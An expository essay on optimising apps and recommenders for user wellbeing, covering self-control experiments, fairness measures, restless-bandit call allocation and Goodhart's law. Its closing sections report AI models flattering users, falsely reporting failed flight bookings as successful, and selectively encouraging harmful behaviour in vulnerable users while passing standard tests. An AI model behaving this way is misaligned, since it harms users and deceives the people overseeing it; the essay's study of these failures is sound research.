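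To measure temptation, the researchers gave another random group a tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps, a form of self-binding. Changes took effect the next day, and users mostly couldn't override a limit once they reached it. Nobody was paid to set limits, but 78% set ones that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, people would have given up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

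Allcott and colleagues combined these results in a model and estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than the 22 minutes that the limits saved, because each day's overuse also strengthens the habit. The estimate depends on assumptions such as how quickly habits fade. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief about the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that the effect of self-control problems varied widely, from less than 10 extra minutes a day for 22% of participants to more than 100 for 13%.

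Reducing use improved wellbeing only a little. The payments raised an index of wellbeing by 0.09 SD, mainly because people could concentrate better. The effect was about the same in the earlier deactivation experiments. The limits raised the index by 0.04 SD, which was not statistically significant. Neither had a significant effect on happiness or life satisfaction.

People can overuse a product and still be better off with it. The brief puts the loss from self-control problems at about $20 billion a year in the United States, while estimates of a single platform's value to its users run from $50 billion to more than $300 billion. The participants were volunteers in the first months of the pandemic, and the surveys guided them through setting limits that matched their ideal use. A tool hidden in a menu would probably have a smaller effect. But short videos have spread since 2020 and may have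 made the apps harder to put down.

### Software that tells people to stop

A recommender could itself discourage overuse. In *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026) simulated a feed whose two parts have opposite goals. One part gains a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses one when she rejects it. The other gains a point when she avoids the content and loses one when she stays too long. The simulated users acted partly from habit and partly from planning, and the researchers ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user.

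When the feed was optimised only for engagement, most of the users who found its content addictive ended up choosing short-term rewards over healthier activities. Adding the second part reduced this, but many users eventually left the platform. The best results came from "paired training", in which both parts learned from every interaction. Addictive behaviour then fell substantially, and more users alternated between the feed and other activities. Livella and colleagues say this did not reduce engagement.

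Their three-page paper does not report the size of these effects. The users were synthetic and had no friends on the platform, and the researchers acknowledge that addiction persisted under difficult conditions. The simulation also did not measure enjoyment separately. The part that rewards avoidance would score highest with a feed so unpleasant that nobody opened it, and a minimum level of enjoyment would rule that feed out.

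### Food and exercise

Health products face the opposite danger, that people will stop using something good for them. In food recommendation, designers can score every dish for both health and liking. Christoph Trattner and David Elsweiler (2017) compared recipes on Allrecipes.com with official nutritional standards and found that the recipes were generally quite unhealthy and that users interacted most with the least healthy ones. Recommenders tend to favour popular items, so they promoted unhealthy recipes too. Adjusting the scores in favour of healthier recipes helped, but the result depended heavily on which recipes the site offered.

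Suppose an app can suggest a lentil salad that scores 9 for health and 3 for liking, a vegetable curry that scores 7 for both, or macaroni cheese that scores 2 for health and 9 for liking. If the app only maximised health, it would suggest the salad. If it also required a liking score of at least 6, it would suggest the curry. If a user's chance of cooking a dish is a tenth of her liking score, the curry also has the highest expected health score, at 4.9 against 2.7 for the salad and 1.8 for the macaroni. The minimum is then a simple substitute for predicting whether she will cook the meal, which the app may not be able to do.

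People can also tire of a prompt they welcomed at first. Predrag Klasnja and colleagues (2019) tested HeartSteps, an app that encourages people to walk, with 44 adults over six weeks. Up to five times a day, the app randomly either sent a suggestion or sent nothing. At the start of the study, a suggestion increased the number of steps in the next half hour by 66%. The effect then faded, and the average increase over the whole study was 14%, which fell just short of statistical significance.

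For a later version, Peng Liao and colleagues (2020) had the software keep a running total of recent prompts. The total shrinks by 5% at each of the day's five decision points and rises by one whenever the app sends a prompt. For someone who receives every possible prompt, it approaches 20 and then takes nearly three days without prompts to halve. The software compares the steps a prompt is expected to add now with the steps that may be lost later because the prompt raises the total. This can lead the app to withhold a prompt, but the method measures burden only in lost steps. A user who hated the prompts but obeyed them anyway would appear to bear no burden, so a company that cared about enjoyment would still have to ask users how they felt about the prompts.

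### How to apply the floor

Asking users how much they enjoy a product takes effort, and companies already record use, so they may be tempted to treat time spent as a sign of enjoyment. The minimum level of pleasure would then become a minimum level of engagement. If a company required average use to stay within 5% of its current level, it could not offer the time limits from the digital addiction experiment, which reduced use by 16% and which people were willing to pay for. Such a minimum would protect engagement more than an ordinary scoring formula does, because no gain in wellbeing could outweigh a breach of it.

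Ratings can also be misleading, because an app that fails to meet the minimum level of pleasure could pass once enough unhappy users stop giving ratings. The company should therefore keep counting the last ratings of people who have left.

Even if users rate their pleasure honestly, a minimum for every session would forbid unpleasant activities that people have good reason to do. Exercises after a knee operation hurt, and treatment for a phobia often involves facing the thing one fears. A widower may want to read messages about his wife, although each one makes him cry. Enforcing the minimum would also require predictions, because nobody can rate a session before it happens.

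The alternatives are to average over all users each month, or over each person's use for a longer period such as six months. With a floor of 6, these rules catch different problems:

| Situation | Every session | All users, each month | Each person, six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each month a patient rates ten painful sessions at 3 and twenty others at 8 | Forbids | Allows | Allows |
| One user in ten rates the app 2 throughout, and the rest rate it 7 | Forbids | Allows | Forbids |
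| An update lowers everyone's rating from 7 to 4 for one month | Forbids | Forbids | Allows |

A company could reasonably combine the monthly average with each person's six-month average. The monthly average would reveal a bad update quickly, and the six-month averages would protect users whom the app never suited. After a single low rating, the app could ask the user whether she wants to continue, rather than end the session for her.

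The right minimum depends on what the product is for. People open a feed largely to enjoy themselves, so its minimum can be fairly high. A coaching app takes up a few minutes a day, so it can be duller, as long as it isn't miserable to use.

Some users will want to go below the minimum, wherever it is set. If a user signs up to train for a marathon, the company can warn her that the first two months will be unpleasant and, if she agrees, exempt the training but not the rest of the app. The exemption should have an end date. Otherwise the company could justify any amount of drudgery by promising a benefit that was always a few months away.

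## How should inequality be limited?

The limit Q(π) ≤ q leaves open what Q should measure. A company could aim for equal levels of wellbeing, equal gains from the product, equal access to it, or equal error rates in the software's judgements about people. A product can meet one of these standards and fail another.

### What should be equal?

Suppose a coaching app's healthy users average 7 out of 10 for wellbeing and its chronically ill users average 5. If the app raises everyone's score by half a point, the gains are equal but the two groups are still two points apart. The same service may also produce unequal gains. If an hour a month with a human coach raises a healthy user's score by 0.5 and an ill user's by 0.25, ill users need two hours for every hour healthy users get to gain as much. To bring both groups to 7, the company would have to give each ill user eight hours a month and healthy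 users none.

Few people would expect a coaching company to do that, since the app didn't cause the illness. Gains are a better test of the product. Comparing levels also assumes that both groups tend to give equally high answers at the same level of wellbeing, whereas a company can estimate gains in a randomised trial without that assumption. Levels still matter for deciding whom to help first.

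A trial of the app's users leaves out people who never install it. Suppose 60% of a town's richer residents use the app but only 30% of its poorer residents do, and every user gains 0.20 SD. The company's data would show no gap in gains between richer and poorer users, but across the whole town, richer residents would gain an average of 0.12 SD and poorer residents 0.06 SD.

Error rates matter when software decides who gets help. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* cites research in which models predicting deaths in intensive care, psychiatric readmissions and asthma attacks performed worse for people of lower socioeconomic status. But equal error rates can create another inequality. Suppose an app looks for signs of depression among 1,000 unemployed users, 200 of whom are depressed, and 1,000 employed users, 50 of whom are. In both groups it detects 80% of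 the depressed users and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. About 67% of the unemployed users it flags are depressed, but only 30% of the employed ones, so a flag is weaker evidence of depression for an employed user. Except in special cases, such as perfect prediction or equal rates of depression, no system can have both equal error rates and flags that are equally reliable in both groups. Joshua Loftus and colleagues discuss this conflict in a 2018 paper, which appears in a course reader by Stoyanovich and Wood, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

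### Four measures

The simplest measure is the group gap, which is one group's average gain minus another's. It doesn't measure inequality within groups. If half the ill users gain 0.30 SD and the other half lose 0.10 SD, their average gain is 0.10 SD, the same as if each had gained 0.10 SD.

The Gini coefficient compares every pair of users:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |wᵢ − wⱼ| / (2n²w̄)

where w̄ is the average score. It is 0 when everyone has the same score and approaches 1 when one person in a large population has everything. It overlooks who is at the bottom, so it wouldn't change if healthy and ill users swapped scores. It also depends on where the scale starts. For two users who score 8 and 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, G is 0.167. If the company relabels the scale to run from 1 to 11, G falls to 0.143, although nobody's life has changed. The coefficient is unsuitable for gains, since some gains are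 negative and the average may be close to zero.

The British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed an index that makes the moral judgement explicit:

A = 1 − [(1/n) Σ wᵢ^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε)) / w̄

The number ε, which here is above 0 and not equal to 1, sets how much inequality matters. With ε at ½, the formula averages the square roots of the scores and squares the result. For scores of 8 and 4 this gives 5.83, so two users at 5.83 would be as good an outcome as one at 8 and one at 4. The actual average is 6, so inequality lowers the value by about 2.9%. The Atkinson index also depends on where the scale starts, and the company cannot determine from data which ε to use.

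The maximin rule selects the policy under which the worst-off person or group does best. John Rawls defended a rule of this kind for a society's basic institutions. The rule gives no weight to anyone else's wellbeing, so it would favour an extra 0.01 points for the worst-off group over an extra three points for everybody else. Applied to individuals, it would make the choice of policy depend on one score out of millions, which might be low because of a bereavement or a mistaken tap.

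### Levelling down

Suppose a product has two users, who score 8 and 4, and the company has capped the gap between them at 4. One update would raise their scores to 9 and 4.5, and another would change them to 7 and 4.

| | (8, 4) | (9, 4.5) | (7, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 4 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.136 |
| Atkinson index, ε = ½ | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.019 |
| Lowest score | 4 | 4.5 | 4 |
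| Sum of square roots | 4.83 | 5.12 | 4.65 |

The cap rules out the first update, which helps both users, but permits the second, which helps neither. A company that maximises average wellbeing wouldn't choose (7, 4) if it could stay at (8, 4). But if it had to replace the old version with one of these updates, the cap would force it to choose (7, 4). A cap on the Gini coefficient or the Atkinson index at its current level would allow (9, 4.5), because both scores rise by the same proportion. It would still rule out (9, 4.4), which is also better for both users.

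Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection, and Derek Parfit gave it its best-known form. It applies to the three coaching programmes described earlier. If the healthy and ill groups are the same size and healthy users gain more, the tailored programme raises healthy users' wellbeing by 0.25 SD and ill users' by 0.15 SD. The company would put everyone on that programme if there were no limit on the gap. The limit leads it to choose the 40/40/20 mix instead, which reduces healthy users' gain to 0.21 SD and leaves ill users' gain at 0.15 SD. The limit's shadow price would show the reduction in average wellbeing, but not that nobody benefits.

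Egalitarians such as the philosopher Larry Temkin reply that equality is one value among several. On this view, (7, 4) is better than (8, 4) in terms of equality but worse overall. Temkin also denies that an outcome can be better in some way only if it is better for someone. For example, many people think it is bad for the wicked to fare better than the good, even if correcting this would benefit nobody.

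The reply may be enough to defend the belief that equality matters, but not to defend a cap on inequality. If equality is one value among several, a large enough benefit to both users should outweigh a loss of equality. Once a policy reaches the cap, however, no benefit can justify more inequality.

Egalitarians can also argue that gaps cause harm. Someone on a social feed may feel less important as a friend's audience grows, or may lose influence over what their community discusses. If W is accurate, the user's score of 4.5 already includes the hurt feelings. It may not include the lost influence, but the company could limit that loss directly, for instance by capping how much of a community's attention one account receives.

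### Putting priority into the objective

Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. A company can apply this view by maximising the sum of the square roots of its users' scores rather than the sum of their scores. At (8, 4), a small gain for the second user counts about 1.41 times as much as an equal gain for the first. The sum of square roots is highest at (9, 4.5) and lowest at (7, 4). It always increases when one person gains and nobody loses, so maximising it never favours levelling down.

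Multiplying scores together gives stronger priority to the worse off, because it is equivalent to adding their logarithms. If two users score 8 and 4, a small gain for the second counts twice as much as the same gain for the first. Economists call the product "Nash welfare". *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Killian, Jain and colleagues, 2023) compares it with two other rules for dividing two units of a resource between two groups. With b units, the first group scores 2b + 1 and the second scores 4(b + 1).

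| Rule | Units for each group | Scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0 and 2 | 1 and 12 | 13 |
| Nash welfare | 1 and 1 | 3 and 8 | 11 |
| Maximin | 2 and 0 | 5 and 4 | 9 |

Giving priority to the worse off doesn't by itself protect them from every loss. The sum of square roots is higher at (9, 3.7) than at (8, 4), so the company would take 0.3 points from the worse-off user to give the other a full point.

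Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve raised a different objection in 2009. Suppose an app must choose between a programme that will bring a user's score to 6.3 for certain and one with equal chances of bringing it to 9 or 4. The second has the higher expected score, 6.5, and the choice affects nobody else. But the average square root is slightly higher for the first, so a prioritarian formula would make the app more cautious than her own interests require.

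A reasonable design would give some priority to the worse off and replace the cap on the gap with a minimum gain for each group. A minimum of zero, meaning that no group loses compared with the current version, would rule out (9, 3.7) and allow (9, 4.5). The company should still measure the gap, because an unexpected one can reveal a fault in the system.

### A target that hid need

American health systems use software to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex needs extra help from nurses and more appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019; reprinted in full by Stoyanovich and Wood) examined a widely used commercial algorithm of this kind at a large academic hospital. The study covered 43,539 White patients and 6,079 Black patients. The hospital automatically selected patients in the top 3% of risk scores for the programme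 and asked doctors to consider others above the 55th percentile.

At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The algorithm didn't use race. It predicted medical costs, and Black and White patients with the same risk score went on to have roughly the same costs. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so predicted cost understated their need relative to White patients. To explain the lower costs, the researchers point to barriers to getting care, lower trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients.

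To measure the bias, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new algorithms to predict different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The group selected by chronic conditions accounted for less of the spending (12.1% instead of 16.5%) but more of the illness.

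The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Changing the target to a combination of predicted health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. These results come from stored data, so they don't show how many patients received better care.

A limit on unequal access would not have revealed the bias. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 18% of the people in the programme, so they seemed to be getting more than their share. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias only when they compared patients' risk scores with their health.

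### Choosing whom to call

The hospitals assumed that the patients in greatest need would benefit most. ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, instead uses software to predict who will respond to help. ARMMAN sends automated voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers. About 90% of these women live below the World Bank's international poverty line, according to *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026). Roughly 22% drop out within three months. Health workers can phone women to encourage them to keep listening, but they can make only 1,000 calls a week for 200,000 women, according to *Finite-Horizon Single-Pull Restless Bandits* (2025).

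The software treats this as a "restless multi-armed bandit", a type of problem named after slot machines. Each woman is an "arm", and calling her is like pulling it. The arms are "restless" because women start or stop listening whether or not anyone calls. A woman counts as engaged in a given week if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. The model estimates her chance of being engaged the following week, with and without a call.

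Working out the best plan for thousands of women exactly is impractical, so the software gives each woman a priority score called the Whittle index. This is the smallest bonus for *not* calling her that would make a planner indifferent between calling and not calling. If the planner looked only one week ahead, the index would be roughly the amount by which a call raises her chance of listening. Here are three invented women who have stopped:

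| | Chance of listening without a call | With a call | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 70% | 75% | 5 points |
| Bina | 10% | 50% | 40 points |
| Chitra | 5% | 10% | 5 points |

Bina gets the call. Asha will probably start listening again without one. Chitra is the least likely to start again, perhaps because her husband takes the phone to work, but she ranks no higher than Asha.

*Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) tested the method on 23,003 women over seven weeks. In one group, the software chose who to call. A second group received the same number of calls in order of enrolment, and a third received calls only on request. The software's calls prevented 622 of the 1,944 drops in engagement seen in the third group, a reduction of 32% (p = 0.044). Calls in order of enrolment prevented only 101. The difference between the two ways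 of choosing was less certain (p = 0.098).

In the first week, the software chose women from four of its 40 clusters of similar women, favouring those with a high predicted chance of success. Calling women in order of enrolment reached 20 clusters. The method works by being selective, but this could leave some kinds of women without calls week after week. The total number of engagement drops can't show whether that happened.

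ARMMAN began using the system in April 2022 and has since served more than 350,000 mothers with it. A later version was trained to make better calling decisions rather than the most accurate forecasts. In a trial with 3,000 women in each group, Verma and colleagues report 1,765 engagement drops in the control group, 560 fewer with the later version, and 181 fewer with the earlier approach.

*Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) looked for effects on health behaviour in a randomised trial with 34,453 women. In the first two of its three cohorts, 30.6% of the women who received calls were taking calcium after giving birth, compared with 24.4% of similar women in the control group (p = 0.041). Most survey questions showed no significant difference, and neither did the third cohort. The comparison also excluded women who hadn't answered the health worker's call, but couldn't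 exclude their counterparts in the control group. The women who remained may have been easier to reach and more interested in advice than the control group, so the evidence for better health behaviour is weaker than the evidence for more listening.

### Making the calls fairer

One remedy is to guarantee everyone some chance of help. *Planning to Fairly Allocate* (2021) sets a minimum probability that each person receives an intervention, then maximises the total benefit. With 1,000 calls a week for 200,000 women, the minimum can't exceed 0.5% a week, which would make the system a pure lottery. A minimum of 0.25% would use half the calls and leave the other half for targeting. Li and Varakantham also add fairness constraints in *Efficient Resource Allocation with Fairness Constraints in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022), and report little loss of total benefit in their experiments.

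An equal chance of help doesn't produce equal outcomes. Killian and colleagues describe a diabetes programme with a limited number of blood sugar monitors. One group of patients improves quickly with a monitor, another improves slowly, and a third improves without one. Maximising total benefit favours the quick group, while sharing monitors equally wastes some on the third. To achieve similar outcomes, the programme has to let the slow group keep the monitors about twice as long. In a simulation of digital diabetes care, the researchers found policies that made outcomes three times more balanced while keeping 90% of the greatest possible gain, but they have not tested these policies on patients.

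### Do digital health tools widen gaps?

Tiffany Veinot and colleagues argued in 2018 that health technology can widen inequality through differences in who has access to it, who takes it up, who keeps using it and how much it helps them. These differences multiply, so if poorer users in the town described earlier also gained only 0.10 SD each, the average gain would be 0.12 SD among richer residents, four times the 0.03 SD among poorer ones.

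Some evidence suggests that products benefit people unequally. Max Western and colleagues (2021) pooled trials of digital programmes that encourage physical activity. The programmes increased activity among people of higher socioeconomic status but had no clear effect among people of lower status. A walking app may do little for someone who works two jobs and lives beside a main road.

ARMMAN shows that a digital service can reach poor people if it is designed for the phones they already have. Its results are also weak evidence that extra help matters more to people who are less engaged. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that their third cohort showed no significant benefit because those women were already listening more, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results. Because everyone in the programme had already enrolled, we can learn little from it about people whom digital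 services never reach.

### Finding out who is worse off

A company can't check or limit a gap between groups without knowing who belongs to each group. Leaving race out of the hospital algorithm did not prevent the bias, and researchers could detect it only because the hospital recorded both race and health. *Fairness of Exposure in Online Restless Multi-armed Bandits* (2024) criticises an earlier method because it needs to know each person's group in advance and could still distribute help unfairly within a group.

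Collecting this information carries risks. A leak could expose someone's illness, religion or sexuality to an employer or a violent relative. The company might later use the data for advertising, or a government might demand it. People who fear this may refuse to answer or avoid the service, and they may be the people the company most needs to hear from. ARMMAN doesn't collect caste or religion. According to *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022), its partners tested for fairness using education and income as markers of disadvantage. That is a sensible compromise, but it could miss discrimination between women with the same income and schooling.

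A company can guess people's groups from their names or addresses instead of asking them, but this creates a sensitive record that they never agreed to, and wrong guesses make inequality look smaller than it is. If two groups are the same size and the company puts a random 20% of each in the other group, the measured gap is only 60% of the true gap. The tailored coaching programme's gap of 0.10 SD would be measured as 0.06 SD and just meet the limit.

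A company could instead compare users by need, such as their wellbeing before they used the product. It would have to compare them with similar people who didn't use it, because people who start at a low point often improve anyway. For groups such as ethnic minorities, the company could survey a sample of volunteers and have an independent organisation hold their answers and report only the average gain for each group. The volunteers might not be typical. Averages for very small groups could also identify people, so the organisation would have to withhold some results.

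## What goes wrong when a wellbeing measure is optimised hard?

A survey score can track people's wellbeing accurately until software starts choosing whatever raises the score. In a 1975 work on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people rely on them for control, which is now called Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it, and each calls for a different precaution.

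### Four ways a measure stops working

The option that scores highest on an imperfect measure usually owes part of its score to chance. Suppose a company tests 100 new rankings whose true effects on wellbeing follow a bell curve around zero, mostly within 0.02 SD. The company measures each effect with a standard error of 0.03 SD, which takes about 2,200 answers in each group. On average, the winner will appear to raise wellbeing by 0.08 SD, but its true benefit will be about 0.008 SD. The company has still picked a better ranking than average, but has overestimated the gain tenfold.

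The result can be worse if a few errors are enormous. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), Goodhart's law is weak when errors follow a bell curve, as they do here. But if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme true benefits, a higher score goes with a worse result among the top-scoring options. A bug that hid the survey from unhappy users under one ranking could produce such an enormous error.

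A relationship that holds in ordinary cases may also fail beyond them. In a coaching app's records, people who sleep eight hours might be happier than people who sleep six. Software that extrapolated from this trend would recommend eleven. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that typical choices avoid this problem, but that optimising too hard takes a system out of the typical range. This failure is harder to anticipate than measurement error because the relationship can change suddenly.

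Sometimes the company increases something that accompanies wellbeing but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a model that learns to score written answers. If informative answers tend to be long, the model may learn to reward length, and the system it trains will write longer answers that are no better. Similarly, happy people may comment on many posts because they have close friends. Persuading a lonely user to comment on strangers' posts would increase how much she comments without giving her close friends.

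Finally, other people change their behaviour to exploit the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a possibly untrue story in which British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to kill for the reward. On a social feed, publishers and politicians have the strongest reasons to do this.

### Values the objective leaves out

Optimising even an accurate measure can do harm if it covers only part of what people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world in which the things people value compete for limited resources, such as users' attention, and a system's objective covers only some of those things. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a system that keeps optimising any fixed objective of this kind will eventually leave people worse off than when it started, with no limit to how much worse.

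Their example is a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and community wellbeing. They give the system only the first two, because the others are harder to measure. Total value is the sum of all four, and the squares of the four amounts may add up to no more than 100, so each extra unit costs more than the last. Here is one path through the model:

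| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and community wellbeing, each | System's score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best for people | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system's score rises throughout. At first people benefit too, so a company that checked early would see no reason to stop.

The loss in this table is modest because neither omitted value can fall below zero. The loss can be unlimited only if at least one omitted value can fall far enough to be disastrous. The theorem also assumes that more of each thing is always better, that the system eventually pushes its objective as high as it can go, and that nobody changes the objective. Finally, it assumes, roughly, that pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns and rising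 costs are often enough to satisfy this last condition.

Real products don't fit all of these assumptions. Companies revise their objectives, users can leave, and some good things, such as sleep and mood, support each other. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that every wellbeing product will end badly, but it does show that early gains are poor evidence that further optimisation is safe.

Constraints protect the values they name. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a system has to hold every unmentioned value at its starting level, any rise in a suitably chosen score is a real gain. In the example, however, holding diversity and community wellbeing at 7 would leave no room for improvement. Floors of 5 on both would produce the best outcome, a total of 20. A floor of 5 on diversity alone would produce a total of 17.2, with community wellbeing at zero. The limits on autonomy, pleasure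 and inequality likewise protect only those three things, so optimisation can still reduce anything that is in neither the objective nor the limits, such as users' privacy or savings.

Another remedy is to revise the objective regularly so that it covers what currently matters most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this leads to improvement if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react. Since users can take months to adapt to a new recommender, a wellbeing product would have to change quite slowly to meet the second condition.

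### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In December 2017 the Facebook researchers Ginsberg and Burke reviewed the evidence on social media and wellbeing in *Hard Questions*. They concluded that people tend to feel worse after passively reading posts and better after interacting with others, especially close friends. In one experiment, students who were assigned to read Facebook for ten minutes were in a worse mood that evening than students assigned to post or chat with friends. In one of the correlational studies, people who sent or received more messages and comments reported improvements in loneliness and depression, but this association held only for one-on-one interaction, not for broadcasting updates.

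Facebook also had a commercial problem, because comments, likes and reshares had declined during 2017. According to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report on documents disclosed by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, staff devised a new measure, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), in just over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and used experiments to predict how much more people would post if they received extra likes or comments.

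Facebook gave a post 1 point for each like, 5 for each emoji reaction or reshare without text, and 30 for each "significant" comment. A comment with about five different words could qualify as significant. Facebook then adjusted the points for how close the two people were, multiplying by 0.3 for strangers. Before that adjustment, a post with 100 likes and two friendly comments would earn 160 points, while one with 10 likes and 20 five-word insults would earn 610.

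Facebook announced the change on 11 January 2018. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on the site but to find that time more valuable. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz's Wall Street Journal account of the internal documents, reports that time spent fell. Metz cites a later internal note that says time spent looking at the feed rose during 2018.

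Publishers and political parties in several countries soon complained that the formula rewarded divisive and negative posts. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, told Facebook that a divisive post about white people had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, while articles on self-care and animals struggled. He wrote that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change, and parties in Spain said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. BuzzFeed and the parties had an interest in blaming Facebook.

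Facebook's internal research supported much of what they said. In repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said the quality of their feeds had declined. A memo that November reported that negative comments on posts linking to BuzzFeed and other publishers were associated with more clicks. By 2019, data scientists had also found that posts which drew angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. More encouragingly, users found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances.

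In spring 2020 Facebook reduced how much it boosted civic and health posts for the comments and reshares it expected them to attract as they spread. Early tests had shown that this reduced false content. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg would not extend the change more widely if it meant a material loss of "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). Facebook had introduced this measure as a means to wellbeing, but by then it had become a reason to reject a fix. That autumn, staff planned to cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero.

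Facebook disputes parts of this story. A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change" and that the company had researched it extensively and tested several versions before launch. Another spokesman, Andy Stone, pointed out that some political divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation.

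The case is also weaker evidence against optimising wellbeing than it may seem, because Facebook optimised interactions rather than a measured wellbeing score. Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* points out that the company inferred the link between interactions and wellbeing from earlier research and published no evaluation of the results. The leaked six-month comparison found no difference in general wellbeing. A score based on users' own answers would have been harder for publishers to exploit, since an insult that attracts comments may not leave readers satisfied, although software can learn to influence those answers too.

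### Chatbots that learn from approval

A chatbot writes its own content, so its score can become misleading even when no publishers are involved. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and anger, and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

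The update included a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment and doesn't report an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

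The checks before launch shared a weakness with the training, since both relied partly on approval. Users in a small trial liked the model, and the automated evaluations generally looked good, though no evaluation required for launch tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. OpenAI released it because the trial users liked it, and later said this was the wrong decision. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the withdrawal, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

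*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained language models over several rounds on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users described a temptation such as taking drugs. In another, they asked the model to book a flight, but the booking tool failed. The original model's behaviour was almost entirely acceptable in both. After a few rounds, the trained models encouraged drug use, because the simulated users rated supportive replies highly. They also claimed that failed bookings had succeeded.

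In these first tests, all the users rewarded harmful replies. In a later test of the therapy setting, only 2% of users did. The model learned to identify these users from details of their background and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

The team also asked models to write out their reasoning before replying. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing, so a company can't treat its software's stated concern for users as evidence that a suggestion helps them.

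The users were simulated, so the study can't show how many real people would reward such replies. It does show that if even a few would, training on ratings can find those people. The models were also small and are now old, but the same behaviour appeared in every size the team tested from a second model family.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a long-term experiment in which sycophancy had small but lasting effects on the typical user. Letting people choose between sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions did not reduce their preference for the sycophantic one, so better controls alone would probably not solve the problem. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) cites work by Cheng and colleagues in which an AI that fully affirmed people's opinions made them less willing to repair their relationships.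 It also made them trust the AI more, so a company that measured trust would have counted the result as a success.

*Position* (2026) calls for language models optimised for wellbeing, but it also regards sycophancy as a predictable result of training that rewards affirmation. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), about 9% of the discussions of ChatGPT expressed serious concern about sycophancy, while some users described it as helpful, including for mental health. Approval ratings can't show which of these users benefit.

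### Raising the score without raising wellbeing

A product optimised for a wellbeing survey could raise its scores through shortcuts that don't improve wellbeing. Manheim and Garrabrant call the most direct kind "metric manipulation", in which someone changes the measure and nothing else. Field evidence on such shortcuts in wellbeing surveys is lacking, but simple arithmetic shows they could easily change scores more than a feed's real effects do.

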